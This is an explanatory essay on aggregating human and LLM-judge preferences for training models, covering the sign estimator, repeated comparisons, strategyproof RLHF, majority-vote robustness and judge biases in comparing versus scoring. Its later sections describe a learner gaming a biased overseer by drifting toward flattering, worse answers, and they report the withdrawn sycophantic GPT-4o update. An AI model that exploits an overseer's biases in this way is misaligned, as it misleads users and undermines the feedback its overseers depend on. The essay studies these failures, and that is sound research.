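Standard training can also misestimate how much users care about one feature relative to another. Suppose three equally common types of user all value a unit of accuracy at 1, but value a unit of humour at −4, 1 and 6, so the average value of each feature is 1. When two answers differ only by a unit of accuracy, the more accurate one wins 73% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit correctly estimates a gap of 1. When they differ only by a unit of humour, the funnier one wins 58% of the time. The estimated gap is then 0.33, a third of the true average, because users have strong and opposite feelings about humour.

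The error matters when the features conflict. An answer with two more units of humour is better on average than one with one more unit of accuracy, by 2 − 1 = 1. A reward model fitted to the single-feature pairs would score the accurate one 0.34 higher. Yet if users compared the two answers directly, they would choose the funnier one 58% of the time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose using only the direction of such majorities and ignoring their size. Standard fitting chooses scores to match the win rates as closely as possible, while the sign estimator chooses scores whose order agrees with as many individual votes as possible. Majorities of 51% and 99% both indicate only which of two options should score higher.

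This gives the right order if users' values are spread symmetrically around the average, meaning that for every user who values an option above its average, another values it equally far below. Two options with the same average value then each win half the time, because users' deviations cancel. Raising one option's average raises its win rate, so the majority always prefers the option with the higher average. The humour example meets this condition, with deviations of −5, 0 and 5.

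Aouad and colleagues also derive that, when feature differences follow a normal distribution, standard fitting averages the users' values but weights each user by the variance of their answers, so confident users get less weight. Under this assumption, doubling all of a very confident user's values only halves their weight, so their influence levels off, which again comes close to one person, one vote. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the most confident users are ignored in the limit.

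A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a set of values to each simulated person, treated those values as the truth, and generated votes from them. Standard fitting missed the direction of the average values by 63° and the sign estimator missed it by 41°, where 90° would mean no relation. The sign estimator disagreed with the true average preference on just under 8% of pairs, compared with about 13% for standard fitting.

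The simulated values were not designed to be symmetric, so the method may tolerate some asymmetry. But the simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and real people's votes may not. The guaranteed bound on the sign estimator's error also shrinks slowly, with the inverse cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes.

The sign estimator doesn't help in the opening example, where the asymmetry is large. The average gap is 1.4 in B's favour. The majority's gaps are 4.4 units from that average in A's direction, and the minority's are 6.6 units from it in B's direction. Because most users prefer A, the sign estimator ranks A first, as standard fitting does.

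### More than one answer from each person

A 57% win rate could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, by 0.29. One anonymous answer per person isn't enough to distinguish that population from the divided one. If each person answered the same question twice, independently, the two answers would match 95% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time in the uniform one.

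Shirali and colleagues prove that when answers are anonymous, most practical methods can't even estimate how widely values vary between people. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough to estimate this variation, and the researchers use the estimate to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained model towards the answers with the highest average value. The correction is only approximate, because the amount of variation doesn't fully determine the average.

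In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many answers each person must give to determine the order of the options' average values. If the closest two options differ by Δ in average value, the number needed grows only as log(1/Δ), and no method can make it grow more slowly. A simple method that estimates the gap between two options for each person, caps it at the largest possible value and averages the capped estimates can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ answers per person, because the cap biases the estimates.

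One of their better methods works as follows. If someone picks A in $W$ out of $d$ answers, it estimates their gap as

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

If each person answers once, every estimate is 1 or −1, so the method counts votes. With more answers, people who always answer the same way get larger estimates than people whose answers vary. In the opening example, the method needs about 50 answers from each user before it ranks B first. The logarithm leaves out a constant that rises steeply with the largest gap, so saturated preferences still take many answers to measure.

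The 50 answers also have to be independent, and someone who is asked the same thing 50 times will probably remember their earlier answers. Real data contain far fewer answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. They also offer a version that asks a few people many questions and everyone else very few. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average.

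A developer who knows each user's type can ask panels of five, each with three majority users and two minority users, and keep only unanimous verdicts. The odds of a unanimous verdict for A rather than B are $e^{3+3+3-8-8} = e^{-7}$, or about 1 to 1,100. The exponent is five times the average gap, so unanimous panels pick the right answer. But only about one panel in 9,400 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-like formula that reliably finds the best model has to discard every panel that disagrees. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids discarding this data but requires more training and storage.

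A chatbot that knows something about its users can give them different answers, which isn't possible when people must share one outcome, such as a thermostat setting. In the example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority would produce an average value of 5 units, compared with 3.2 for giving everyone B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee for Nash learning to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each person answers only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

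### The case for one person, one vote

If the strength of a preference counts, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the developer asked users for their gaps and averaged the replies. Majority users could get answer A by reporting 6 instead of 3, and minority users could then get the other answer by reporting 80. In a vote between two fixed options, nobody can gain by lying.

Collecting only comparisons doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate if the developer infers strength from consistency. A majority user who prefers A by 3 would normally pick B in two or three answers out of 50. By picking A every time, that user would be indistinguishable from someone with an enormous preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who answer comparisons as if they had different values. It shows that, under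 one method of pooling labellers' values, a single labeller can reduce the average value of the result almost to zero by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ labellers, any method under which honesty is always the best policy can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best average value. This follows from a classic theorem in voting theory, which shows that such methods must essentially either obey one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, they propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated values for each feature. Someone already above the median can't move it by exaggerating. Under further assumptions, labellers then gain little from lying, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and answers increase. But in the panel of five, the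 median gap is 3 in favour of A, so a median rule applied to that gap would side with the majority.

Even honest answers may not be comparable between people. If the minority's gap were 2 and its noise level 0.25, its answers would be the same, but A would have the higher average value, by 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. Gölz and colleagues, Aiyer and Shao, and Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone has the same noise level and that everyone's values fit the same scale from 0 to 1. Without such an assumption, or outside evidence such as response times, a method that infers the strength of people's preferences from the consistency of their answers may just give more weight to decisive people.

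One person, one vote still compares people, because it treats a preference of strength 3 and one of strength 8 as equally important. Its advantage is that everyone can see the rule and nobody has to prove how much they care. Shirali and colleagues, who favour average value, acknowledge that the choice of rule is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who pools comparisons in the standard way also makes that choice, but the weight each person gets then depends on how consistently they answer and which options they happen to see.

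## When does coarse feedback protect against a miscalibrated overseer?

Coarse feedback can protect a learner from a single overseer who exaggerates without meaning to, much as counting votes can protect a group from people who exaggerate on purpose.

Suppose the best temperature for a room is 22 °C, the room is at 20 °C, and the overseer reports how many degrees too cold or too hot it is. The controller moves the thermostat by half the reported amount. If the reports are accurate, the room goes to 21 °C, then 21.5 °C, then 21.75 °C. If each report is ten times the true error, the overseer first reports that the room is 20 degrees too cold, and the controller sets it to 30 °C. The overseer then reports that it is 80 degrees too hot, and the controller sets it to −10 °C. Each correction makes the error four times as large.

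If the overseer multiplies every error by $s$ and the controller moves by a fraction $k$ of the report, each correction multiplies the remaining error by $1 - ks$. The room settles only if $ks$ is below 2. A designer who knew that $s$ was 10 could restore the original behaviour by setting $k$ to 0.05, but $s$ may be unknown or differ from person to person. A controller that receives only "warmer" or "cooler" gets the same answers whatever $s$ is, so it can still bring the room close to 22 °C in half-degree steps.

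Neither controller protects against a biased overseer. If the overseer is the person beside the cold window, who wants 24 °C, both controllers leave the room about two degrees too warm.

Whether an overseer's error is harmless also depends on the form of the feedback. Comparisons stay correct under any distortion that keeps scores in order, but signs stay correct only if zero also stays where it is. For example, if the target is 22 °C, an overseer who always overestimates the warming needed by 2 degrees will say "warmer" instead of "cooler" between 22 and 24 °C. A thumbs-up has the same weakness because it depends on how strict the overseer is.

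### Comparing against scoring

People may also make fewer mistakes when they compare items than when they score them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh et al., 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people randomly split between two versions. One version asked for numbers, such as the share of a box that a circle filled, and the other showed the items in pairs and asked which number was larger. The researchers then turned each person's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error.

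Shah and colleagues published different figures for the same seven tasks in 2015, and these later figures are probably safer to use. Each cell of the table lists the result for comparing first, then the result for scoring.

| Task | Wrong order, 2014 | Wrong order, 2015 | Median time, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
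| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their figures measure how often people disagreed with each other. The most dramatic 2014 result, for city distances, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3. With about 50 people in each group, a 3-point difference could be chance. The advantage for circles and piano notes remained. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, by 27% to 56%.

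Scale error can't explain these differences, because the researchers compared each person's scores only with that person's other scores. Someone who doubles every distance still ranks them correctly.

Comparisons can be more accurate than scores because someone can see that one circle is larger than another without being able to tell that it fills 34% of its box and the other 31%. The experiments suggest that people don't compare circles by privately estimating each area and reporting which estimate was larger. If they did, anyone who had the estimates could work out the comparisons, and asking for comparisons directly would gain nothing. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that says no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data measure.

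Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the true gap between two items is also 1. Subtracting one score from the other gives an error with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the order is wrong 24% of the time. A direct comparison is a separate measurement with its own noise, and if that noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the order is wrong 2% of the time.

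Shah and colleagues also estimated actual values by pooling the answers of five randomly chosen people, repeating this 100 times for each of three tasks. After they rescaled all estimates to run from −1 to 1, the average squared error for city distances was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.44 with comparisons and 0.51 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods were about equally noisy, scores did slightly better, with an error of 0.35 against 0.36 for comparisons.

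Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks. For city distances, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for scores. This correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the 0.09 is odd: it fits the 46% error rate of 2014 much better than the 20% of 2015. Pooling may also have lowered the correlation for scores, because a few people who overestimate distances by thousands of miles can dominate an average.

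### The break-even point

A comparison gives less detail than a score, so the better method depends on how noisy each one is. Let $\sigma_c$ be the noise in a score and $\sigma$ the noise in a comparison. Shah and colleagues prove that comparing gives the lower worst-case error if

$$b_u\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2,$$

and that scoring does if $b_\ell\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$. The constants $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend on how widely the items' values range relative to the noise, but not on the number of items or answers. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which method is better.

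However, the two constants are very far apart. If values lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, then under the 2014 constants comparing is guaranteed to win only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring only if scores are less than about 0.4% as noisy as comparisons. Most real cases must fall in between, where neither guarantee applies.

For many items of nearly equal value, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold. With the same number of answers, comparing beats scoring if σ is less than $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, times $\sigma_c$. If people compared items by privately scoring each one and subtracting, σ would be 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, so scoring would be better, but a modest gain in the accuracy of comparisons would reverse this. If a comparison takes half as long as a score, the learner can collect twice as many in the same time, and the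 limit rises to 1.6 times $\sigma_c$. The limit falls when the gaps between items are large and the answers nearly certain.

Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing. This seems sensible because the results vary so much from task to task.

### Lawyers, paintings and captions

Comparisons may also help experts doing complicated work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers used different prompts to produce three levels of quality for each task. The attorneys gave 1,539 scores using rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth set numbers of points, and made 1,530 choices between two answers. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for choices and 0.15 for rubrics, and choices took less than half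 the time.

Choices and rubric scores differed much less on single judgements. Choices agreed with the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%, but pooling turns a modest advantage per judgement into a nearly perfect order. The study also tested rubrics, not overall scores, so the problem may be the lists of criteria rather than the numbers. The prompts that set the intended order may also have changed the polish of an answer as well as its substance.

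Smaller studies have mixed results. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged three categories of paintings on five qualities, and they agreed more when comparing than when scoring in at least 14 of the 15 combinations. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took about 14 seconds to compare abstract pictures and 25 to score them, but some raters agreed better with the others when they scored. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing was not significantly faster among eight people. Comparing captions requires about twice as much reading, which may cancel the advantage of an easier decision.

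### When distorted scores still help

In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Jingyan Wang and Nihar Shah prove that reviewers' scores can be more useful than their rankings alone, even if each reviewer uses the scoring scale differently and an adversary chooses the distortions.

Wang and Shah's simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, with each reviewer randomly assigned one paper. Each reviewer turns a paper's true value into a score through an unknown increasing function. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so a rule based on rankings can only guess. Picking the paper with the higher score may be no better. If one reviewer's scores all lie between 0 and 1 and the other's all lie between 1 and 2, the lenient reviewer's paper always wins, and it is the better paper only half the time. They prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

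A randomized rule can. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(x) = \frac{x}{1+x},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, it tosses a coin. If they differ by 1, it picks the higher one 75% of the time, and if they differ by 9, 95% of the time.

Suppose the papers are worth 0.6 and 0.4, one reviewer reports true values, and the other adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 1.6 against 0.4, and the rule is right 77% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 1.4 against 0.6, and the rule is right 28% of the time. The average is 52.5%. When leniency puts the wrong paper ahead, the lead is smaller because the difference in quality partly offsets the leniency. The rule beats chance because it is less likely to pick the higher-scoring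 paper when the lead is small.

This is a version of the two-envelope problem. Two envelopes contain different numbers, and a player opens one at random and guesses whether it holds the larger number. In 1987 Thomas Cover described a strategy that is right more than half the time whatever the numbers are. The player draws a random threshold from a distribution that covers the whole number line, and guesses "larger" if the number in the open envelope is above the threshold. If the threshold falls between the two numbers, the guess is always right. Otherwise it is right half the time.

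In the reviewing example, the number in the open envelope is the strict reviewer's score minus the lenient one's. It is −0.8 if the strict reviewer has the better paper and −1.2 if not. The rule's advantage over guessing is half the chance that a random threshold falls between those two numbers. With this choice of $w$, that chance is about 5%, so the advantage is about 2.5 percentage points.

The theorem guarantees that the rule beats guessing, but an adversary can make the advantage arbitrarily small. The rule is right 50.08% of the time if the lenient reviewer adds 10 instead of 1, and 50.001% of the time if they add 100. With several pairs of reviewers, the learner can apply the rule to each pair and take a majority vote, which keeps the chance of success above one half. But at 50.08%, it would take about 1.5 million pairs for the correct answer's expected lead to reach two standard errors.

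When scores are trustworthy, the rule does worse than picking the higher score. In a simulation with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both reviewers perfectly calibrated, the rule was wrong nearly 40% of the time, while picking the higher score would have made no mistakes. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the rule was wrong about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for picking the higher score.

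Wang and Shah extend the result to longer lists, where each reviewer sees two items and all true orders are equally likely. Their method starts with a ranking that agrees with all the reviewers' comparisons. It then applies the randomized rule only to neighbouring items whose order those comparisons leave open, so it never overrules a reviewer's comparison. On average over the possible orders, the method is more likely to recover the full ranking than any method that ignores the scores.

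The result doesn't conflict with the Mechanical Turk experiments. Wang and Shah assume that scores and rankings from the same person agree, which they consider reasonable for careful work such as peer review but not for quick online tasks. A learner may still do better by asking for comparisons if they are more accurate than scores.

### One vote each

With several overseers, one person's scale error can ruin an average. If nine people report that the office is 1 degree too cold and a tenth reports that it is 1,000 degrees too hot, averaging the reports would lower the temperature by about 99 degrees. If they vote only on direction, the result is nine to one for making the office warmer.

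Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, use majority voting to train neural networks across many machines. Each machine estimates the gradient and sends only its signs, as in signSGD, and a server updates each parameter according to the majority sign. A faulty machine can do no worse than send wrong signs, whereas if the server averaged full gradients, a single infinite value from one machine could ruin the whole model.

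Bernstein and colleagues prove that training still works if fewer than half the machines are faulty and the noise in each gradient is symmetric with a single peak. The faulty machines may rescale, scramble or reverse their estimates, but how they do so can't depend on the estimates' values. Part of the error bound grows like $1/(1-2\alpha)$, where α is the faulty share, so three faulty machines out of seven multiply that part by seven. In a test with seven machines, an image classifier still learned from ImageNet photographs when three machines reversed every sign, though the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

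A machine that blindly reverses its estimate helps by accident whenever the estimate was wrong. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, consider adversaries that know the true gradient, see everyone else's estimates and coordinate their votes. Their strongest attack is always to vote against the true sign. If each honest machine is right with probability $p$, correct votes make up a share $(1-\alpha)p$ of the total on average. For this to exceed one half,

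$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If honest machines are right 75% of the time, adversaries must make up less than a third of all machines. With 30 adversaries and 60 honest machines, 45 votes are right on average and 45 are wrong. The limit is 47% if honest machines are right 95% of the time, and 9% if they are right 55% of the time.

Mengoli and colleagues tested this by training on handwritten digits with 27 machines. With 64 images per batch, training failed when more than 33% of the machines were adversarial. Increasing the batch to 512 images made the honest machines' signs more reliable, and training succeeded even when 48% were adversarial. They ran each setting once, so the exact limits are uncertain.

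Honest votes become less reliable near the optimum, where the gradient is small compared with the noise, so a small group of adversaries can stop the learner just short of it. Suppose honest office workers' impressions of the ideal temperature vary around 22 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If 10% of all voters always say "warmer", the vote is evenly split at 22.14 °C. If 30% do, it is evenly split at 22.57 °C. If the temperatures people asked for were averaged instead, a single person could change the room's temperature by any amount.

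A controller can limit each person's influence and still use the amounts they report. If everyone reports the error in degrees, one absurd number has little effect on the median, which points the same way as the majority and also gives the controller a step size. As with pooled preferences, though, both the majority vote and the median limit the influence of people who really do care a great deal.

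### Room for false answers

Even with only one overseer, a method can guard against wrong answers by checking the overseer's answers against each other. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to teach robots from comparisons of two stretches of motion. If each answer alone could eliminate candidate reward functions, as in Jin and colleagues' method, one false answer could eliminate the true one. The method therefore collects answers in batches and eliminates only the candidates that disagree with too many answers in a batch.

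Suppose the best office temperature is 22 °C, and the overseer says "warmer" at 19 °C, "cooler" at 21 °C and "cooler" at 23 °C. The answer at 21 °C is wrong. A learner that trusts all three answers concludes that the best temperature is between 19 and 21 °C. A learner that keeps every temperature consistent with at least two of the answers is left with everything below 23 °C. This range includes 22 °C, but the learner has ruled out much less.

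For a batch of $N$ answers, the designer sets γ, the largest share that might be false. The learner keeps every candidate reward function that agrees with at least $(1-\gamma)N$ answers, rounded down. With ten answers and a γ of 20%, a candidate must agree with at least eight, so the true reward function is kept if no more than two answers are false.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with a program in place of a person and flipped some of the program's answers at random. They compared the method with a standard one that fits a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives average scores on the true reward over five runs.

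| Simulated task | Standard, no false answers | Conservative, no false answers | Standard, 30% false | Conservative, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Make a two-legged figure walk | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Make a humanoid stand up | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

The conservative method lost between 9% and 21% of its score when 30% of the answers were false, while the standard method lost between 35% and 70%. However, these results used a γ equal to the actual share of false answers, which a designer wouldn't normally know. In a separate walking test with 20% false answers, setting γ to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero made the results much worse.

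The guarantee depends on the number of false answers in each batch, not the average across batches. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being false, about a third of batches of ten answers would contain more than two false ones. With a γ of 20%, the true reward function would have a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. Candidates close to it might survive, especially if most mistakes occurred when the two motions were almost equally good.

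A consistent bias is harder to protect against. Suppose the overseer always prefers the faster of two motions, even when the slower one is safer and better. If 30% of the pairs in a batch involve this conflict, a γ of 30% keeps the true reward function, but it also keeps one that overvalues speed. The method reduces the number of questions by asking only about pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree. Once these two are the main candidates left, most questions will be about speed against safety, and the overseer's wrong answers will eliminate the true reward function.

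## When does coarse feedback amplify an overseer's errors?

Suppose a plain answer is better than a flattering one by 0.1 points, but the overseer's bias adds 0.2 points for flattery. The overseer then prefers the flattering answer by 0.1 points. If the overseer gave scores, the learner would still get the wrong order, but it could tell that the gap was only 0.1. With a comparison, the learner gets the same label as it would if the flattering answer were better by 10 points.

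Comparisons omit the size of the difference between two answers, which matters once the learner combines several judgements. Suppose it sees ten pairs, and the plain answer is better by 0.1 in nine of them and by 10 in the tenth, for an average lead of 1.09. Scores biased by 0.2 toward the flattering answer would still give the plain answer an average lead of 0.89. In comparisons with the same bias, the flattering answer wins nine times out of ten, although an unbiased overseer would have picked the plain answer every time. A Bradley–Terry model with a single weight for flattery, fitted to those comparisons, would give the flattering answers a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2.

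Random errors soften this effect, so a small bias distorts comparisons most when the overseer is otherwise very consistent. If the overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level of 1, the bias lowers the plain answer's win rate in a close pair from 52.5% to 47.5%. With enough comparisons, the learner infers that the flattering answer leads by 0.1, as it would from scores. With a noise level of 0.02, the same bias lowers the win rate from 99.3% to 0.7%.

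The bias also reverses more comparisons as the options get closer in quality, because it stays the same size while the gaps shrink. Suppose the true gaps between flattering and plain answers follow a normal curve around zero, and the overseer makes no random errors. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a bias of 0.2 points reverses 0.8% of comparisons. At 1 point, it reverses 8%. At 0.1 points, it reverses 48%, and the flattering answer wins almost every time.

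Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found this pattern in language models used as judges. They added source labels and other citation-like material to one answer in each pair. GPT-5.5 picked that answer 86% of the time when the two had the same content, 50.5% of the time when it was slightly less specific than the other, and essentially never when it left out or weakened a necessary step in the argument.

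Training favors whatever wins the overseer's comparisons, so it steers a learner toward pairs that the overseer misjudges. Suppose the overseer adds a bonus of 0.2 points to whichever of two answers is more flattering. The learner can win each round by making its answers slightly more flattering and 0.1 points worse than before. After 50 rounds its answers are 5 points worse, though the overseer preferred the new version every time. A direct comparison with the original answers would reveal the decline, because the bonus would still be only 0.2 points. If the bonus grew with the amount of flattery, even that comparison could fail, and numerical scores would mislead the learner too.

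### Comparing can strengthen the bias itself

So far we have assumed that the overseer has the same bias when comparing answers as when scoring them. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing increases the bias, because a judge who sees two answers side by side concentrates on the features that differ most visibly.

They tested this on two sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. One set has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks better but doesn't. The other has 1,131 judgements of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the people.

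| Judge | Tricky pairs, scoring | Tricky pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when comparing the tricky pairs, since guessing would be right on half of them. Comparing instead of scoring lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points but lowered GPT-4o's by only 2, which suggests that comparing reduces accuracy less for stronger judges. On ordinary pairs, part of the advantage of comparing may come from how the researchers used the scores. They took the single score that the judge wrote down, which produces more ties than averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, as they did on the tricky pairs.

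Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but picked it anyway.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how specific distractions affected four open models acting as judges. They had another model rewrite answers to be more assertive, wordier and more technical, or more sycophantic, without changing the facts. On MT-Bench, they recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then checked whether rewriting the other answer reversed the preference. They also made a simplified version of IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, with 400 prompts whose formatting rules a program can check. This let them produce answers that followed the rules equally well and differed only in style.

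| Judge | Reversed, scoring | Reversed, comparing | Equal answers tied, scoring | Equal answers tied, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 33% | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 38% | 93% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 38% | 87% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9% | 32% | 88% | 7% |

Overall, the rewriting reversed about 35% of comparisons and 9% of preferences based on scores. The three distractions had almost the same average effect, and large judges did no better than small ones. The judges could call a tie when comparing but rarely did, even when two answers followed the rules equally well.

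A developer could exploit this weakness. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models whose answers appear in MT-Bench, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

The reversals on MT-Bench aren't necessarily errors, because the test measures changes from the judge's first preference, not from a correct answer. Some users might reasonably prefer a more confident or more polite answer. The formatting test gives clearer evidence of error, because the judges had instructions to consider only the formatting rules.

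### Robust or just insensitive?

Scores might resist distractions because they barely respond to anything, including the quality they are meant to measure, much as a thermometer stuck at 20 °C is unaffected by both direct sunlight and the temperature of the room.

On a whole-number scale from 1 to 7, an answer that scores 5 has to gain two points to overtake one that scores 6. A comparison between two answers may be almost evenly balanced, so a small shift in the judge's preference can reverse it. Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which can be fractions, yet 85% to 93% of equal answers got identical scores. Presumably either they rounded the scores or the judges put nearly all their probability on one number.

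Another of their tests shows that the scores weren't completely insensitive. They took answers that broke one, two or three formatting rules and made them more assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but scores still identified the better answer about as often as before.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the best evidence that scores hide real differences. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, its scores tied 60% of the time, while its comparisons tied only 4%. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, separate reference scores favoured one answer. GPT-5's comparisons picked that answer 78.5% of the time, rising from 66% where the reference scores were closest to 94% where they were furthest apart.

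Choosing answers by comparison captured 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, against 21% for scores. Five hundred deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures. In a stricter test, judges had to pick the best of four answers, and Landesberg counted how much text they processed. For both judges, comparing every pair then did worse than scoring.

Low reversal rates therefore probably reflect both real resistance and insensitivity, in proportions nobody has measured. A fairer test would make an answer slightly worse in substance in some trials and change only its style in others. If style changes shifted judgments equally under two formats, the better format would be the one under which judgments shifted more when the substance got worse.

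### Near-equal scores and unstable winners

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same two good answers 50 times, in random order, for each of 29 tasks, and scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons disagreed with the judge's most common verdict on that task. Disagreement was above 20% for 28% of tasks and reached 56% in one case. It could exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie.

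The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can suggest a difference in quality even when the scores give little evidence of one.

However, the scores were also unreliable. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if two answers truly differed by 0.36, a single pair of unrounded scores would rank them wrongly about a third of the time. Both answers also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale to show which was better.

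Repeating the comparison reduces this kind of error. On average, the majority of 11 comparisons matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, though for the less stable half of the tasks even 50 were not enough. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero reduced the disagreement to 3% for one judge and 8% for the other. But this also removes the inconsistency that a learner could use to infer that two answers are close.

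### Do people make the same mistakes?

None of these experiments adds a distracting feature to an answer and measures how people react when they compare answers and when they score them. Studies with people give only indirect evidence.

Attorneys recovered the intended order of legal answers far better by comparing answers than by using rubrics, but they may have relied partly on length. Yang and colleagues had returning attorneys judge 300 pairs after reversing which answer in each pair was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the attorneys' advantage over chance, or 11 of 17 percentage points. The test doesn't show that comparing made a length bias worse, because a thorough legal answer may need to be long and the researchers didn't repeat the test with rubrics.

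*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings and comparisons from people for 500 pairs of answers. The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs, but they favoured different answers on only 14%. On the other 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. People called 31% of pairs equal when comparing and gave equal ratings to 41%. Comparisons produced a winner for two-thirds of the pairs whose ratings tied, and ratings produced a winner for more than half of the pairs that tied in comparisons. Each format therefore seems to reveal differences that the other misses, although random error would also produce some of these disagreements.

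Bansal and colleagues also found that the disagreements were concentrated among answers of similar quality, where people may give a feature more weight in one format than in the other. They found no sign that people preferred longer answers in either format. Given these findings and the earlier experiments on circles and piano notes, it is unsafe to assume that people share the weaknesses of model judges.

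### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of binary feedback going wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, together with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

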